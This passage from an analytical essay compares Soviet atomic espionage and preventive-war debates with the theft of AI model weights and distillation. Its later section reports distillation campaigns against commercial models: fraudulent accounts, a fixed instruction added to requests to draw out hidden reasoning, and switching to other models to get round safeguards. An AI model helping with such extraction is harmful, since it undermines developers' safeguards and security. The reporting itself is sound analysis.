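The finding about authoritarian governments is also less solid than it looks. Every strike on a country without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, but most democracies that tried to build a bomb, such as Britain and France, were allies of the states best able to attack them. Democracies with hostile neighbours have been less safe. For example, Egypt planned an attack on Israel's nuclear programme in 1967, and Pakistan considered attacking Indian nuclear sites in 1984.

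Rachel Whitlark puts more weight on individual leaders. In her 2021 book *All Options on the Table*, based largely on archival studies of American and Israeli decisions, she argues that leaders seriously consider preventive force when they enter office believing that the spread of nuclear weapons is very dangerous and doubt that a particular rival can be deterred. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson make a good comparison because they faced the same Chinese programme within about a year of each other, and Kennedy was much more alarmed by it. The comparison is imperfect because Johnson made his decision after Moscow had refused to help and while he was trying to contain a war in Vietnam.

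There are too few cases to separate these explanations. Iraq accounts for about half of the attacks in the table, so a finding about attacks on nuclear programmes is partly a finding about Saddam Hussein. The count of attacks considered is also incomplete, since governments rarely publicise plans they have dropped. Before 1988, researchers had little evidence of the American discussions about China, and records of other cases may still be classified. American files tend to open first, which probably makes Washington look more inclined than other governments to consider preventive attack.

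### How long the attacks delayed the programmes

Much in the illustration depends on D, which is difficult to measure even after an attack. Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* examines whether bombing nuclear facilities affects proliferation. Other writers have debated this mainly by citing the 1981 raid on Osiraq.

Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said after that raid that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have produced three, four or five bombs. Several senior American officials later agreed that the raid had worked, and in 1991 Dick Cheney, then secretary of defense, thanked the pilots for making the war against Iraq easier. By their account, D was at least ten years.

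The case against such attacks is stronger. France had supplied Iraq's Osiraq reactor for peaceful purposes, and it was under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, so Iraq would have had difficulty using it for a bomb. A Belfer Center policy brief argues that Israel's 1981 raid on the reactor triggered a far more focused and determined Iraqi effort, which was close to success when the 1991 war interrupted it. If that is right, the raid may have brought an Iraqi bomb closer. The raid also made the programme harder to find. Israel could see the reactor, but the programme the United States bombed in 1991 included sites it did not know about.

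The two opinions rest on different guesses about what Iraq would have done with an undamaged reactor. The Washington Institute notes that Iraq took about a year after the raid to decide how to proceed, and warns against relying on technical estimates alone to predict how long a country will take to rebuild. A government may hurry, wait until its enemies lose interest, or put small plants inside ordinary industrial sites. Syria is not known to have replaced its reactor, but a civil war began there within four years of the raid, so it is unclear from this case how long bombing alone would have delayed a determined government.

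The Belfer Center brief also distinguishes a raid on one research reactor from an attack on a country that is mastering the whole process of making nuclear fuel. Israel's two raids were of the first kind, and the attacks on Iran that began in June 2025 were of the second.

### The strikes on Iran since June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began a twelve-day bombing campaign against Iran, which the United States joined by hitting the nuclear complexes at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. According to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say* (2026), the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. American intelligence agencies had estimated before the attacks that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium and build a bomb in about three to six months, and afterwards they raised the estimate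 to nine months to a year.

By these estimates, the strikes caused a delay of about six months, far shorter than Robert Johnson had expected from a strike on China. In the formula above, a strike that causes a six-month delay is worth at most about half of one year's loss, even if it is certain to succeed and the rival is about to build a bomb.

The estimated delay was so short because the bombs hit the plants but may have missed the enriched uranium. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which the IAEA calculates would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The agency believed that about half of it was in tunnels at Isfahan. Most of the enrichment work is done by the time uranium reaches 60%, so a country with that stock needs only a small plant to finish. A programme at this stage is past the step that delayed the Soviet Union for so long.

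The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. President Donald Trump said a main reason was to prevent Iran from getting a bomb, though his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, also said that Washington had to act before an Israeli attack provoked Iranian retaliation. American forces concentrated on Iran's leadership and conventional forces, and Israel hit several nuclear sites. After two months, American intelligence still estimated that Iran would need up to a year to build a bomb. Some analysts thought few major nuclear targets remained that were easy and safe to destroy.

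The second campaign was also very expensive. Iran cut off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil, a response Fuhrmann had listed as possible years earlier. This set off a global energy crisis. The two sides agreed a truce in April, but it did not hold. By late August the war was draining American military stocks and Iran's nuclear programme remained unresolved, according to Ben Ari's *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (2026). In mid-November American aircraft were still bombing missile sites in Iran, and Bahrain and Kuwait were shooting down drones, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Fuhrmann and Kreps's conclusion that states will accept substantial costs seems to fit the 2026 war better than it fits the Cold War cases.

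The true delay may already be longer than six months. *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any of the damaged facilities since June 2025. Tulsi Gabbard, the former US director of national intelligence, had written much the same earlier in the year. Seventeen months after the first strikes, nobody has produced public evidence of an Iranian bomb. However, the intelligence estimate was of how quickly Iran could build a bomb if it tried, not a forecast that it would.

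But inspectors, who visited Iranian sites almost daily before June 2025, have since been allowed into only one major facility, the Bushehr power plant. In a report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, 2026). The agency also still does not know exactly where Iran's newer enrichment plant at Isfahan is. It had planned to inspect the plant on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began (The Times of Israel, *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, 2026).

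Bombing has therefore made it harder to judge whether more bombing is needed. In Bas and Coe's model, a government with poorer information is more likely both to be surprised by a rival's bomb and to start a war by mistake. Debs and Monteiro would expect such a government to be more willing to attack on suspicion. The February 2026 campaign may be an example, since Gabbard testified that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment plants. The example is doubtful, though, because the United States and Israel had other reasons for attacking and the missing uranium was a real worry.

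The threat of further strikes also obstructs the usual remedy. Iran told the IAEA that it would not discuss the return of inspectors while Trump kept threatening its nuclear sites. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026) reports that in July American intelligence analysts judged continued strikes unlikely to soften Iran's position. Iran would have to give up its uranium first and trust Washington not to attack afterwards, which is Fearon's commitment problem with the weaker side doubting the stronger side's promise.

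Some Iranians now argue for building the nuclear weapons that the attacks were meant to prevent. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, urged the leadership to consider leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and to revise its defence doctrine, according to The Insider's *AP* (2026). A growing number of clerics and officials also want to drop Iran's pledge not to build nuclear weapons. If the leadership agrees, the strikes will have pushed Tehran towards the bomb, as the Belfer Center brief says the Osiraq raid pushed Baghdad.

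## Whether the theft made preventive war more or less likely

Soviet spies could have changed the chance of an American attack in two ways. They could have affected the motive (how much American leaders feared a stronger Soviet Union and wanted to act on that fear) and the opportunity (how long an attack remained feasible).

The theft began to reduce the opportunity for preventive war in 1945, when almost nobody in Washington knew how much the spies had taken. It added to the motive mostly after the Soviet Union had tested its bomb, through the test's early date, the arrest of Klaus Fuchs and perhaps the Korean War.

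### The years the theft took away

Holloway estimates that without stolen intelligence, Soviet scientists would have tested a bomb in 1951 or 1952, which would have extended the American monopoly by 16 to 40 months. The United States was far stronger in those years than in 1947. It had about 300 bombs by 1950 and, as Holloway told the Nuclear Museum, about 1,000 by 1953. It was rearming quickly after June 1950, and its soldiers were fighting Chinese troops in Korea from that autumn.

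Truman's administration took pains to confine the fighting to Korea and did not treat China's intervention as a cause for a wider war, according to *Should We Fear This?* (Weathersby, 2002), a study of Stalin's decisions based on Soviet documents. If the Soviet Union had not tested a bomb in 1949, American officials would have had no reason to fear an atomic attack. With several hundred bombs and an army in retreat, Truman might then have listened to the people who wanted to widen the war.

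When Theodore Hall, the youngest of the Los Alamos spies, volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union in 1944, he said it should keep up with the American work so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference, according to notes from the KGB's files. In 1995, after the American government released the decrypted cables that exposed him, he wrote that without his help to Moscow, history might have led to atomic war, for example through the bombing of China in 1949 or the early 1950s. If he had helped to prevent that, he accepted the charge of having changed history, though he called such talk "purely hypothetical".

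Hall's first date is hard to defend because the United States let the Communists win the Chinese civil war without sending its own forces to stop them, even though it was the only country with the bomb for most of that time. The early 1950s are more plausible because Americans and Chinese were then fighting each other. But China had signed a defence treaty with Moscow in February 1950, so an atomic attack on China risked bringing the Soviet army into Western Europe whether or not Stalin had a bomb. Hall's own contribution was also smaller than he implied, since Fuchs delivered the same design and Hall's version mainly helped the Soviets to trust it.

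There are also three objections to the wider claim that the spies prevented a war. One is that Truman would have been president for all the extra time the American monopoly would have lasted without the spies. Even by Holloway's longest estimate, the Soviets would have tested a bomb by the end of 1952. Eisenhower, who did wonder whether the United States might have a duty to start a war, took office in January 1953. Truman's small military budgets suggest that he had no such war in mind.

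The extra bombs might not have been enough, either. Holloway described a study from Sarov, the Russian weapons laboratory, which found that the roughly 1,000 American fission bombs of 1953 would not have won a war against the Soviet Union. By 1957, with thermonuclear weapons, the United States could have turned the country into a radioactive desert. Holloway had seen only a report of this study and did not explain what counted as winning. Still, the finding fits what the Harmon committee had concluded in 1949 about a much smaller attack. A monopoly that ended in 1952 would have been over before the thermonuclear arsenal existed.

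American intelligence would also have been wrong about how much time was left. Without the 1949 test, the CIA would presumably have kept expecting a Soviet bomb in mid-1953, so a government that planned to strike at the last safe moment would again have been too late.

### Stalin, the bomb and the attack on South Korea

The early Soviet bomb may have made a war more likely by making Stalin bolder. Haynes argues in his interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that the bomb contributed to the Korean War. North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, had asked Stalin at least forty-eight times for permission to attack the South. Stalin agreed on 30 January 1950, five months after the Soviet test. North Korea attacked in June, and by early September Matthews and Anderson had both spoken out for preventive war.

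The attack on South Korea frightened people who had never wanted a preventive war. Truman compared it with the aggressions of Hitler, Mussolini and Japan, and concluded that leaving it unchallenged "would mean a third world war", according to the Wilson Center. Wells writes in *Fearing the Worst* that American leaders feared Stalin was ready to start a world war and raced to build up their strategic weapons. So if the spies' work led to the Korean War, it strengthened the American motive for attacking the Soviet Union more than the discovery of their spying did.

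The best evidence of Stalin's reasoning is a Soviet summary of his talks with Kim Il Sung in Moscow in April 1950, which Weathersby quotes at length. Stalin said that the international situation had changed enough to allow a more active policy in Korea, and he gave several reasons:

- The Communists had won in China, which freed Chinese troops to help and showed that the Americans would not fight for the Asian mainland.
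- The new alliance between China and the Soviet Union would make the Americans more hesitant.
- Information from the United States indicated that "the prevailing mood is not to interfere".
- The Soviet atomic bomb and the strong Soviet position in North Korea reinforced that mood.

Haynes's account goes further than this summary, with Stalin saying that because of the Soviet bomb they need not expect Truman to level North Korea with atomic weapons. In the summary, the bomb only strengthens a caution the Americans already felt. Stalin was not confident that it would keep them out, since he said that he and Kim Il Sung still had to ask whether the Americans would intervene. He also told Kim not to count on Soviet troops.

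Weathersby gives the most weight to the information from the United States. She thinks it was probably NSC-48, an American policy paper of December 1949 that left the Asian mainland outside the area the United States would defend. Stalin could have obtained it, she thinks, through a British spy. If she is right, the stolen secret that did most to bring on the Korean War was a statement of American policy rather than information about building bombs.

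The historian Donggil Kim, in *Stalin's Korean U-Turn* (2011), denies that the bomb influenced Stalin at all. He notes that Stalin kept refusing North Korea's requests after the test. The Soviet leadership turned down another on 24 September 1949. On 30 October Stalin rebuked his ambassador for encouraging border attacks that might set off a big war, and in December he agreed with Mao Zedong that China needed years of peace. Weathersby's documents support this account in one respect. The reasons she quotes for the Soviet refusals in 1949 are North Korea's military weakness and the risk that American troops would intervene, and none mentions atomic weapons.

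The timing is weaker evidence than Kim suggests. In April 1950 Stalin claimed that the bomb had made the Americans more cautious, but they learned of it only on 23 September 1949, the day before he refused. Reports of a change in the American mood would have taken weeks or months to reach him. In American RadioWorks' interview *Stalin's Fear of America*, Weathersby says Stalin was extremely worried about war with the United States until at least November 1949. If his worry eased after that, the bomb may have helped, but so may the Communist victory in China that October. By Kim's own account, Stalin's strategy after 1945 was to avoid provoking the United States until he had an atomic bomb and a recovered economy, and the test met the first of those conditions.

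Kim explains Stalin's change of mind by a quarrel with China. On 26 January 1950 Chinese negotiators in Moscow demanded that the Soviet Union give up its naval base at Port Arthur and its rights over a railway in Manchuria. Stalin gave way on 28 January and approved Kim Il Sung's request two days later. Kim argues that Stalin wanted a conflict on China's border that would draw the United States away from Europe and make Mao depend on him. Stalin said much the same in an August 1950 letter to Klement Gottwald, the president of Czechoslovakia. The Wilson Center's *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War?* concludes from the letter that one of Stalin's major goals was to lead the United States and China into a military conflict.

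That letter is weak evidence of what Stalin wanted in January. He wrote it two months after the Americans intervened, partly to explain why the Soviet delegate had been absent when the UN Security Council voted to resist North Korea. He had good reason to present an unwelcome surprise as a plan. In April he had wanted a war so quick that the Americans would have no time to come to their senses, which is hard to reconcile with trying to draw them in.

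Weathersby is therefore more convincing about Stalin's hopes, though Kim explains well why Stalin acted that week. Roos also reports the historian Samuel Wells's view that Mao's agreement to the attack was Stalin's insurance against American intervention, because it meant China would have to send the troops. None of the three historians makes the bomb Stalin's main reason. It was probably one of several things that reassured him, and he might well have agreed to the attack without it.

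The theft also mattered only if the Soviet Union could not have tested a bomb by April 1950 without it. On Holloway's estimate, it clearly could not have. But if the theft saved only the year that some Russian accounts attribute to copying the bomb design, the test might have slipped by as little as five months, to January 1950, and Stalin could have said the same things to Kim Il Sung in April.

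The Korean War did not make an American attack on the Soviet Union easier either. It drew American forces to Asia and left fewer for Europe, at least until rearmament took effect. Stalin told Gottwald that a United States caught up in a struggle with China would be incapable of fighting a third world war in the near future. But the war later made him more pessimistic. Holloway says that Stalin had expected the next great war in twenty or thirty years, but that during the Korean War Moscow began to fear one around 1954 and built up the armies of Eastern Europe. NSC-68 had also named 1954 as the year of greatest danger for the West. So the war made each side more inclined to expect an attack from the other, which could have been dangerous even though it had not made Washington want to attack.

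### Spying and the failure of international control

An agreement to put atomic energy under international control would have removed much of the case for preventive war, because the United States would have had no Soviet arsenal to fear. Russell and Laurence both proposed war only if Moscow refused it. If the spies helped to prevent such an agreement, they added to the motive for war.

The first exposure of Soviet spying came when British police arrested Alan Nunn May, three months before the United Nations began negotiating on the Baruch Plan for international control of the bomb. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who have studied the plan as a precedent for controlling AI, suggest that the case may have made governments less likely to hand control to an international body.

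The theft also left Stalin with less to gain from a deal. By the time negotiations opened, he had had a description of the plutonium bomb for a year, and Fuchs later told him how small the American arsenal was. A leader who expects to have his own weapon soon, and knows that the other side has very few, can more easily refuse a deal. Stalin could also have refused an ultimatum like the one Russell proposed, so in hindsight such an ultimatum was more dangerous than Russell supposed.

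The spies may have worsened relations even before anyone caught them. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. A committee of Truman's advisers had recommended telling Stalin about the bomb and discussing its future. Stalin already knew about the project from his agents, so he knew how much Truman was leaving out. Holloway thinks a franker statement might have reduced some of the bomb's "poisonous legacy", but admits that Stalin might have taken it as a threat.

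Still, the agreement would probably have failed even without the spies. Stalin ordered the crash programme before Gouzenko's defection exposed the spying in Canada, and Holloway believes he would have wanted his own bomb whatever Truman told him. Holloway began his research sympathetic to the physicist Niels Bohr's hope that openness about the bomb could be a basis for cooperation, but gave up that view by the end. Stalin's policy was to show that the bomb did not intimidate him. He scolded his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for being too soft on the West, and told a British journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves.

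The Americans did little to test whether he could be persuaded. Holloway found that between the bombing of Hiroshima and June 1946 the two governments discussed only the creation of a UN commission, not the substance of the problem. The exposure of the spying made an agreement somewhat less likely, but the chance had never been large.

### Reasons for refusal that the theft did not touch

One argument that the theft made no difference is that the Truman administration's reasons for rejecting preventive war would have held even if the Soviet Union had tested its bomb in 1952. The Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe, and Nitze's team expected American voters and European allies to recoil from a surprise attack. Washington also could not have acted on the theft before the Soviet test, because it learned only afterward that Moscow had the bomb design.

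The closest test of this argument is American behaviour during the Korean War. The United States had hundreds of bombs and was fighting two Soviet allies, and the Soviet Union could hardly have hit an American city, yet the United States did not attack it. The test is imperfect because American officials overestimated the Soviet arsenal, and so expected a war with the Soviet Union to be worse than it would have been. Even so, it is the only evidence of how this administration behaved when it had plenty of bombs and strong reasons to be angry with Moscow.

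Some of these reasons were temporary, which weakens the argument. The shortage of bombs, which ruled out an effective attack in 1947, had largely ended by 1951. The growing armed forces could also have made Western Europe harder to overrun. Moral objections might have lasted longer, but they did not stop Kennedy from asking Khrushchev to help with a strike on China, though that would have been a much smaller operation. The evidence that the United States would have refused anyway is therefore strongest for the years before 1949 and weaker for 1951 and 1952, which are the only years that matter for judging what the theft changed.

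The order in which Washington made its discoveries also mattered, because by the time the theft could make anyone more eager to attack, the Soviets might already have been able to retaliate. If American codebreakers had identified Fuchs in 1947, the administration would have known that a Soviet bomb was likely to come well before 1953, while the Soviet Union still had no bomb and no working production reactor. That would have given the advocates of a strike a much better case than they had. Truman would probably still have refused, since he had thirteen bombs and no army to hold Europe, but he would have had to justify his refusal.

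### Where the answers part

Two of the disagreements interact. The theft could have prevented a war by shortening the monopoly only if some crisis in 1950–1952 might have tempted the United States to attack, and the obvious crisis is Korea. If Stalin would not have approved the Korean attack without a bomb, the extra years of monopoly would probably have passed without such a crisis. Truman was still trying to cut the military budget in May 1950, and without a Soviet test he would not have ordered the review that became NSC-68.

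| | American refusal would have held | American refusal would have weakened as the arsenal grew |
|---|---|---|
| **Stalin approves the Korean attack even without a bomb** | The theft made no difference. | The theft made preventive war less likely, because it gave Moscow a bomb before the crisis. |
| **Stalin waits until he has a bomb** | The theft helped to cause the Korean War and the calls for preventive war, but could not have led to an attack. | The theft brought on a crisis but also gave Moscow a deterrent, so its net effect is unclear. |

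The evidence favours the top left of the table. Stalin had reasons for approving the attack that did not depend on the bomb, and Truman refused preventive war both when he had few bombs and when he had hundreds. The top right is the most serious alternative, because nobody can be sure how Truman would have responded to Chinese victories in the winter of 1950 if Moscow had had no bomb. The case that the theft made preventive war more likely is the weakest of the three. It requires that Stalin waited for the bomb and that anger over Korea nearly led to an American attack, and there is little sign that it did.

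This judgement could change if the theft saved much more or much less time than Holloway thinks. The historian Michael Gordin considers it an open question whether the stolen material saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked it so laboriously, though he accepts that it spared them a great deal of uncertainty. If the theft saved less than five months, the Soviet Union would have had a bomb before Stalin approved the Korean attack even without it, and the theft would hardly have mattered. If it saved more than about 41 months, the American monopoly would otherwise have lasted into Eisenhower's presidency, and the case that the theft prevented a war would be much stronger. Work schedules from Sarov for the Soviet Union's own bomb design would narrow the range. So would the files of the GRU, since Haynes says historians know almost nothing about its operations.

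Historians of Stalin's decision rely heavily on a summary of the April talks, which they know through long quotations by the Russian scholars Evgenii Bajanov and Natalia Bajanova. When Weathersby wrote, nobody had found minutes of the meetings. The intelligence reports on the American "mood" would be even more useful than minutes. Haynes's argument would be much stronger if Soviet agents reported that the Soviet test had made the Americans cautious. If they simply passed on NSC-48, the bomb would seem to have mattered little to Stalin's decision.

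New archives are less likely to show whether the United States would still have refused preventive war against a Soviet Union without a bomb, because no president had to make that decision in 1951 or 1952. The most useful American papers would be military estimates from those years of how a war would have gone if the Soviets had few bombs or none. An estimate that the United States could win without losing Europe would weaken the case that Truman would have refused anyway. If planners still expected the Red Army to reach the Channel, as the Harmon committee's figures implied in 1949, another two or three years of monopoly would have offered him little that he wanted.

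## How stolen model weights compare with stolen bomb designs

Soviet spies delivered a bomb design to a programme that was waiting mainly for plutonium. The value of a theft from an AI developer also depends on what the thief lacks.

An AI model such as Claude or GPT consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Training the best models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, but the finished weights are a computer file. Anyone who copies the file and has enough chips can run the model. Some companies release open-weight models, meaning that they publish the weights, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access over the internet.

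A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but a competitor can open customer accounts, send in millions of questions, and train on the answers.

| | Bomb design, 1945 | Model weights | Model outputs (distillation) |
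|---|---|---|---|
| What the thief gets | A description of a bomb | A finished model | Examples for training another model |
| What the thief still needs | Uranium, a reactor, a chemical plant, explosives | Chips and power to run the model | Chips and power to train and run another model |
| From theft to use | Four years and two months | Probably days or weeks, if the chips are ready | Probably weeks or months |
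| How the owner might notice | A defector, a decrypted cable, a confession | Traces of a break-in, or the model turning up elsewhere | Odd patterns in customers' requests |
| How long the theft keeps its value | Decades, since an old bomb still works | Months, against rivals with newer models | Months, unless the copying continues |

Stealing model weights is more like stealing a bomb than a bomb design, because the thief skips the work of making the product. Stolen weights would be more useful than a stolen bomb in one respect, since a bomb explodes only once and a thief can run as many copies of a model as the available chips allow.

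An outsider can put model weights to use quickly. The Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, published the weights of its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. According to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government testing office, downloaded them, ran them on its own cloud servers and had an evaluation ready the next month. A thief would probably be slower, because Z.ai wanted people to run its model and recommended settings for it. A secret model may also depend on software that the thief would have to steal or rewrite.

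Whoever steals model weights needs chips and electricity to use them, much as the Soviet Union needed uranium to use stolen bomb designs. A spy agency that wanted a stolen model for hacking might need few chips, but a country that wanted to use it throughout its economy would need a great many. Chips may be easier to withhold than uranium was. By Ord's account, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore by the end of the war, but low-grade ore was too common for them to control supplies for long. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, and the US government said on 16 November 2026 that it would further restrict China's access to them, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. However, a given level of ability needs fewer chips every year. *Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch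 AI, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match the best models from no more than a year earlier.

Someone who copies a design or a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. The FBI began to suspect Klaus Fuchs more than four years after he handed over the bomb design. Distillation, which trains a new model on another model's answers, is easier to detect because every question passes through the owner's service.

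Stolen weights lose value faster than a stolen bomb design does. A Nagasaki-type bomb could destroy a city in 1955 as well as in 1945, but a model's usefulness often depends on how good the other side's models are. A model that finds flaws in software is most dangerous before defenders with better models have found and fixed the same flaws. It may remain dangerous afterward, because users are slow to install the fixes. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a model some months behind the best, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that were published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each.

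### What rivals are known to have copied

The thefts that American companies and agencies described in public during 2026 were of outputs. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of obtaining more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By October it was accusing seven Chinese developers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives its totals for four of them:

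| Developer | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | Fourteen days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | More than 3.4 million | June and July |

The copiers mostly wanted the reasoning that Claude writes out before it answers, because it teaches a student model how to work through a problem. According to Anthropic, Alibaba got Claude to reveal this reasoning by adding a fixed instruction to every request. Moonshot allegedly passed its customers' questions to Claude and presented the replies to them as the work of its Kimi models.

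In September the American government made a broader accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six companies of copying from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. On 30 September OpenAI said it had broken up a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked the campaign's central group to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Moonshot had previously denied developing its models by distillation.

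The numbers come from companies with a commercial interest in the dispute, and nobody has published the server logs behind them. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, wants tougher protection for American models, but its *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* still labels such figures unverified allegations.

The agencies' advisory is also careless in places. It says that DeepSeek copied several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was released in late September 2025, months after R1 came out. The advisory also says that Moonshot copied a model whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download.

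The general practice of distillation is much better established than the numbers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job notices and official documents, and The Straits Times published the results. The documents describe researchers using American models to produce training material, companies writing software to automate the process, and officials encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. Distillation is not illegal in itself. When American officials complained in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property.

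None of these campaigns took weights, but criminals do steal access to models and the computing power to run them. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, says that underground markets sell access to American models at discounts of up to 97%, and that criminal and state-linked groups break into companies' cloud servers and run their own models there at the victims' expense. So a thief can also steal some of the computing power, which is the scarce input. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, also expects hackers to attack the customised models that large companies increasingly keep on their own servers.

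No theft of a leading developer's model weights is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that none has occurred. Manhattan Project officials wrongly believed that they had prevented any substantial leak.

### The developers' defences

According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, Anthropic says that distillation of its models' reasoning on its own platform fell by 90% to 99% after it added an automatic filter. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some in less than two hours. The company admitted that the filter sometimes blocks legitimate requests, though fewer than one in a thousand, and that it had turned away significant revenue. It had not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the defences, and expected attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other indefinitely.

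These are the company's own early figures and cover only its service. One developer's defences may send copiers to another. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy hacking skills from its model Claude Fable 5, found that the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's. Unnamed sources have claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for the same reason, but IBTimes UK found no public technical evidence for this. The Manhattan Project had a similar weakness, since Fuchs arrived with the British mission and the British had vouched for him.

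NSA, CISA and FBI also advise developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so that the copies are less useful. Beria feared a similar trick, and his physicists had to check the stolen bomb data by experiment. Developers who copy a model can check its answers more cheaply by training a small model on them and testing it. The agencies say that Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such changes.

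Filters and account bans do not protect the weights themselves. Someone who copies the file from a server can distil the model for as long as they like without going through the developer's service.

### How much time a theft could save

Stealing a model saves a rival at most the time it would have needed to match that model itself. The best public guide to that time is the gap between the leading open-weight models, most of which now come from China, and the best closed models, nearly all of which are American.

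Epoch AI measured the gap between open-weight and closed models with an index that combines the results of many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. The average gap was four months, or six when Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher than the closed one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on short tasks and almost seven months older on a long simulated attack on a company's network. AISI treats the second result as weaker because it ran fewer tests of that kind.

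| Estimate | What it covers | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking skills | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking skills of GLM-5.2 | 4 |
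| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking skills of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

By these estimates, stealing the best available model would save a rival four to seven months, minus any time needed to get it running. Estimates of the time the atomic spies saved range from one year to a little over three. Holloway's range of 16 to 40 months is a quarter to nearly half of the time the Soviet crash programme would have taken without the spies.

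The true figure for AI is probably higher than four months. The average gap Epoch found, eight points on its index, was about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Epoch also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and CAISI found a large difference of this kind. On a public test of software engineering, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On CAISI's own private test, they scored 42% and 78%.

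Developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, sometimes for safety reasons. A thief who stole one of those from a laboratory would gain more than the published gap suggests. The gap would also be wider if nobody had been distilling, because the followers' scores already include whatever they gained that way. SCSP concedes that benchmarks alone cannot separate this gain from Chinese engineering progress. A rival that copied nothing might therefore trail by a year or more, though no published estimate settles this. If so, stealing the weights would save about as much time as the lowest estimate of what the atomic spies saved the Soviet Union.

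Stealing weights gives a one-time gain that fades. Suppose a rival is six months behind, steals the leader's newest model and needs a month to get it running. For the next five months, the rival has a better model than it could have built. After that, its own work would have brought it to the same level, so the theft gives it no further advantage unless it used the stolen model to speed up that work.

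### Why stolen methods might matter longer

Research methods could keep their value longer than weights because a developer can use them in every model it trains afterwards. With a stolen technique that halves the computing power needed for training, a rival could train a series of better models on the chips it has. The advantage would last until the rival would have found the technique itself, and it would be especially useful to a country short of chips.

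One atomic example is the centrifuge, which American, British and Soviet teams all gave up on during the war. Small Soviet and American teams made it work afterwards, and it became about 50 times as efficient as the other ways of separating uranium. Ord calls the innovations behind it relatively minor. The centrifuge designs that Khan stole let Pakistan make fissile material year after year, which a stolen bomb could not have done.

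Knowing what doesn't work can also be valuable. Fuchs, for example, warned against a plutonium gun design. A spy inside an AI company could likewise report which expensive training runs had produced disappointing results.

Methods are harder to steal than a file, however, because they usually depend partly on the judgement of the people who use them, as the Soviet trouble with gaseous diffusion showed. A rival might also soon have learned a given technique without a spy, since companies publish some of their methods and researchers change employers. If progress comes mainly from using more chips, stolen methods would help a rival less and a shortage of chips would hold it back more.

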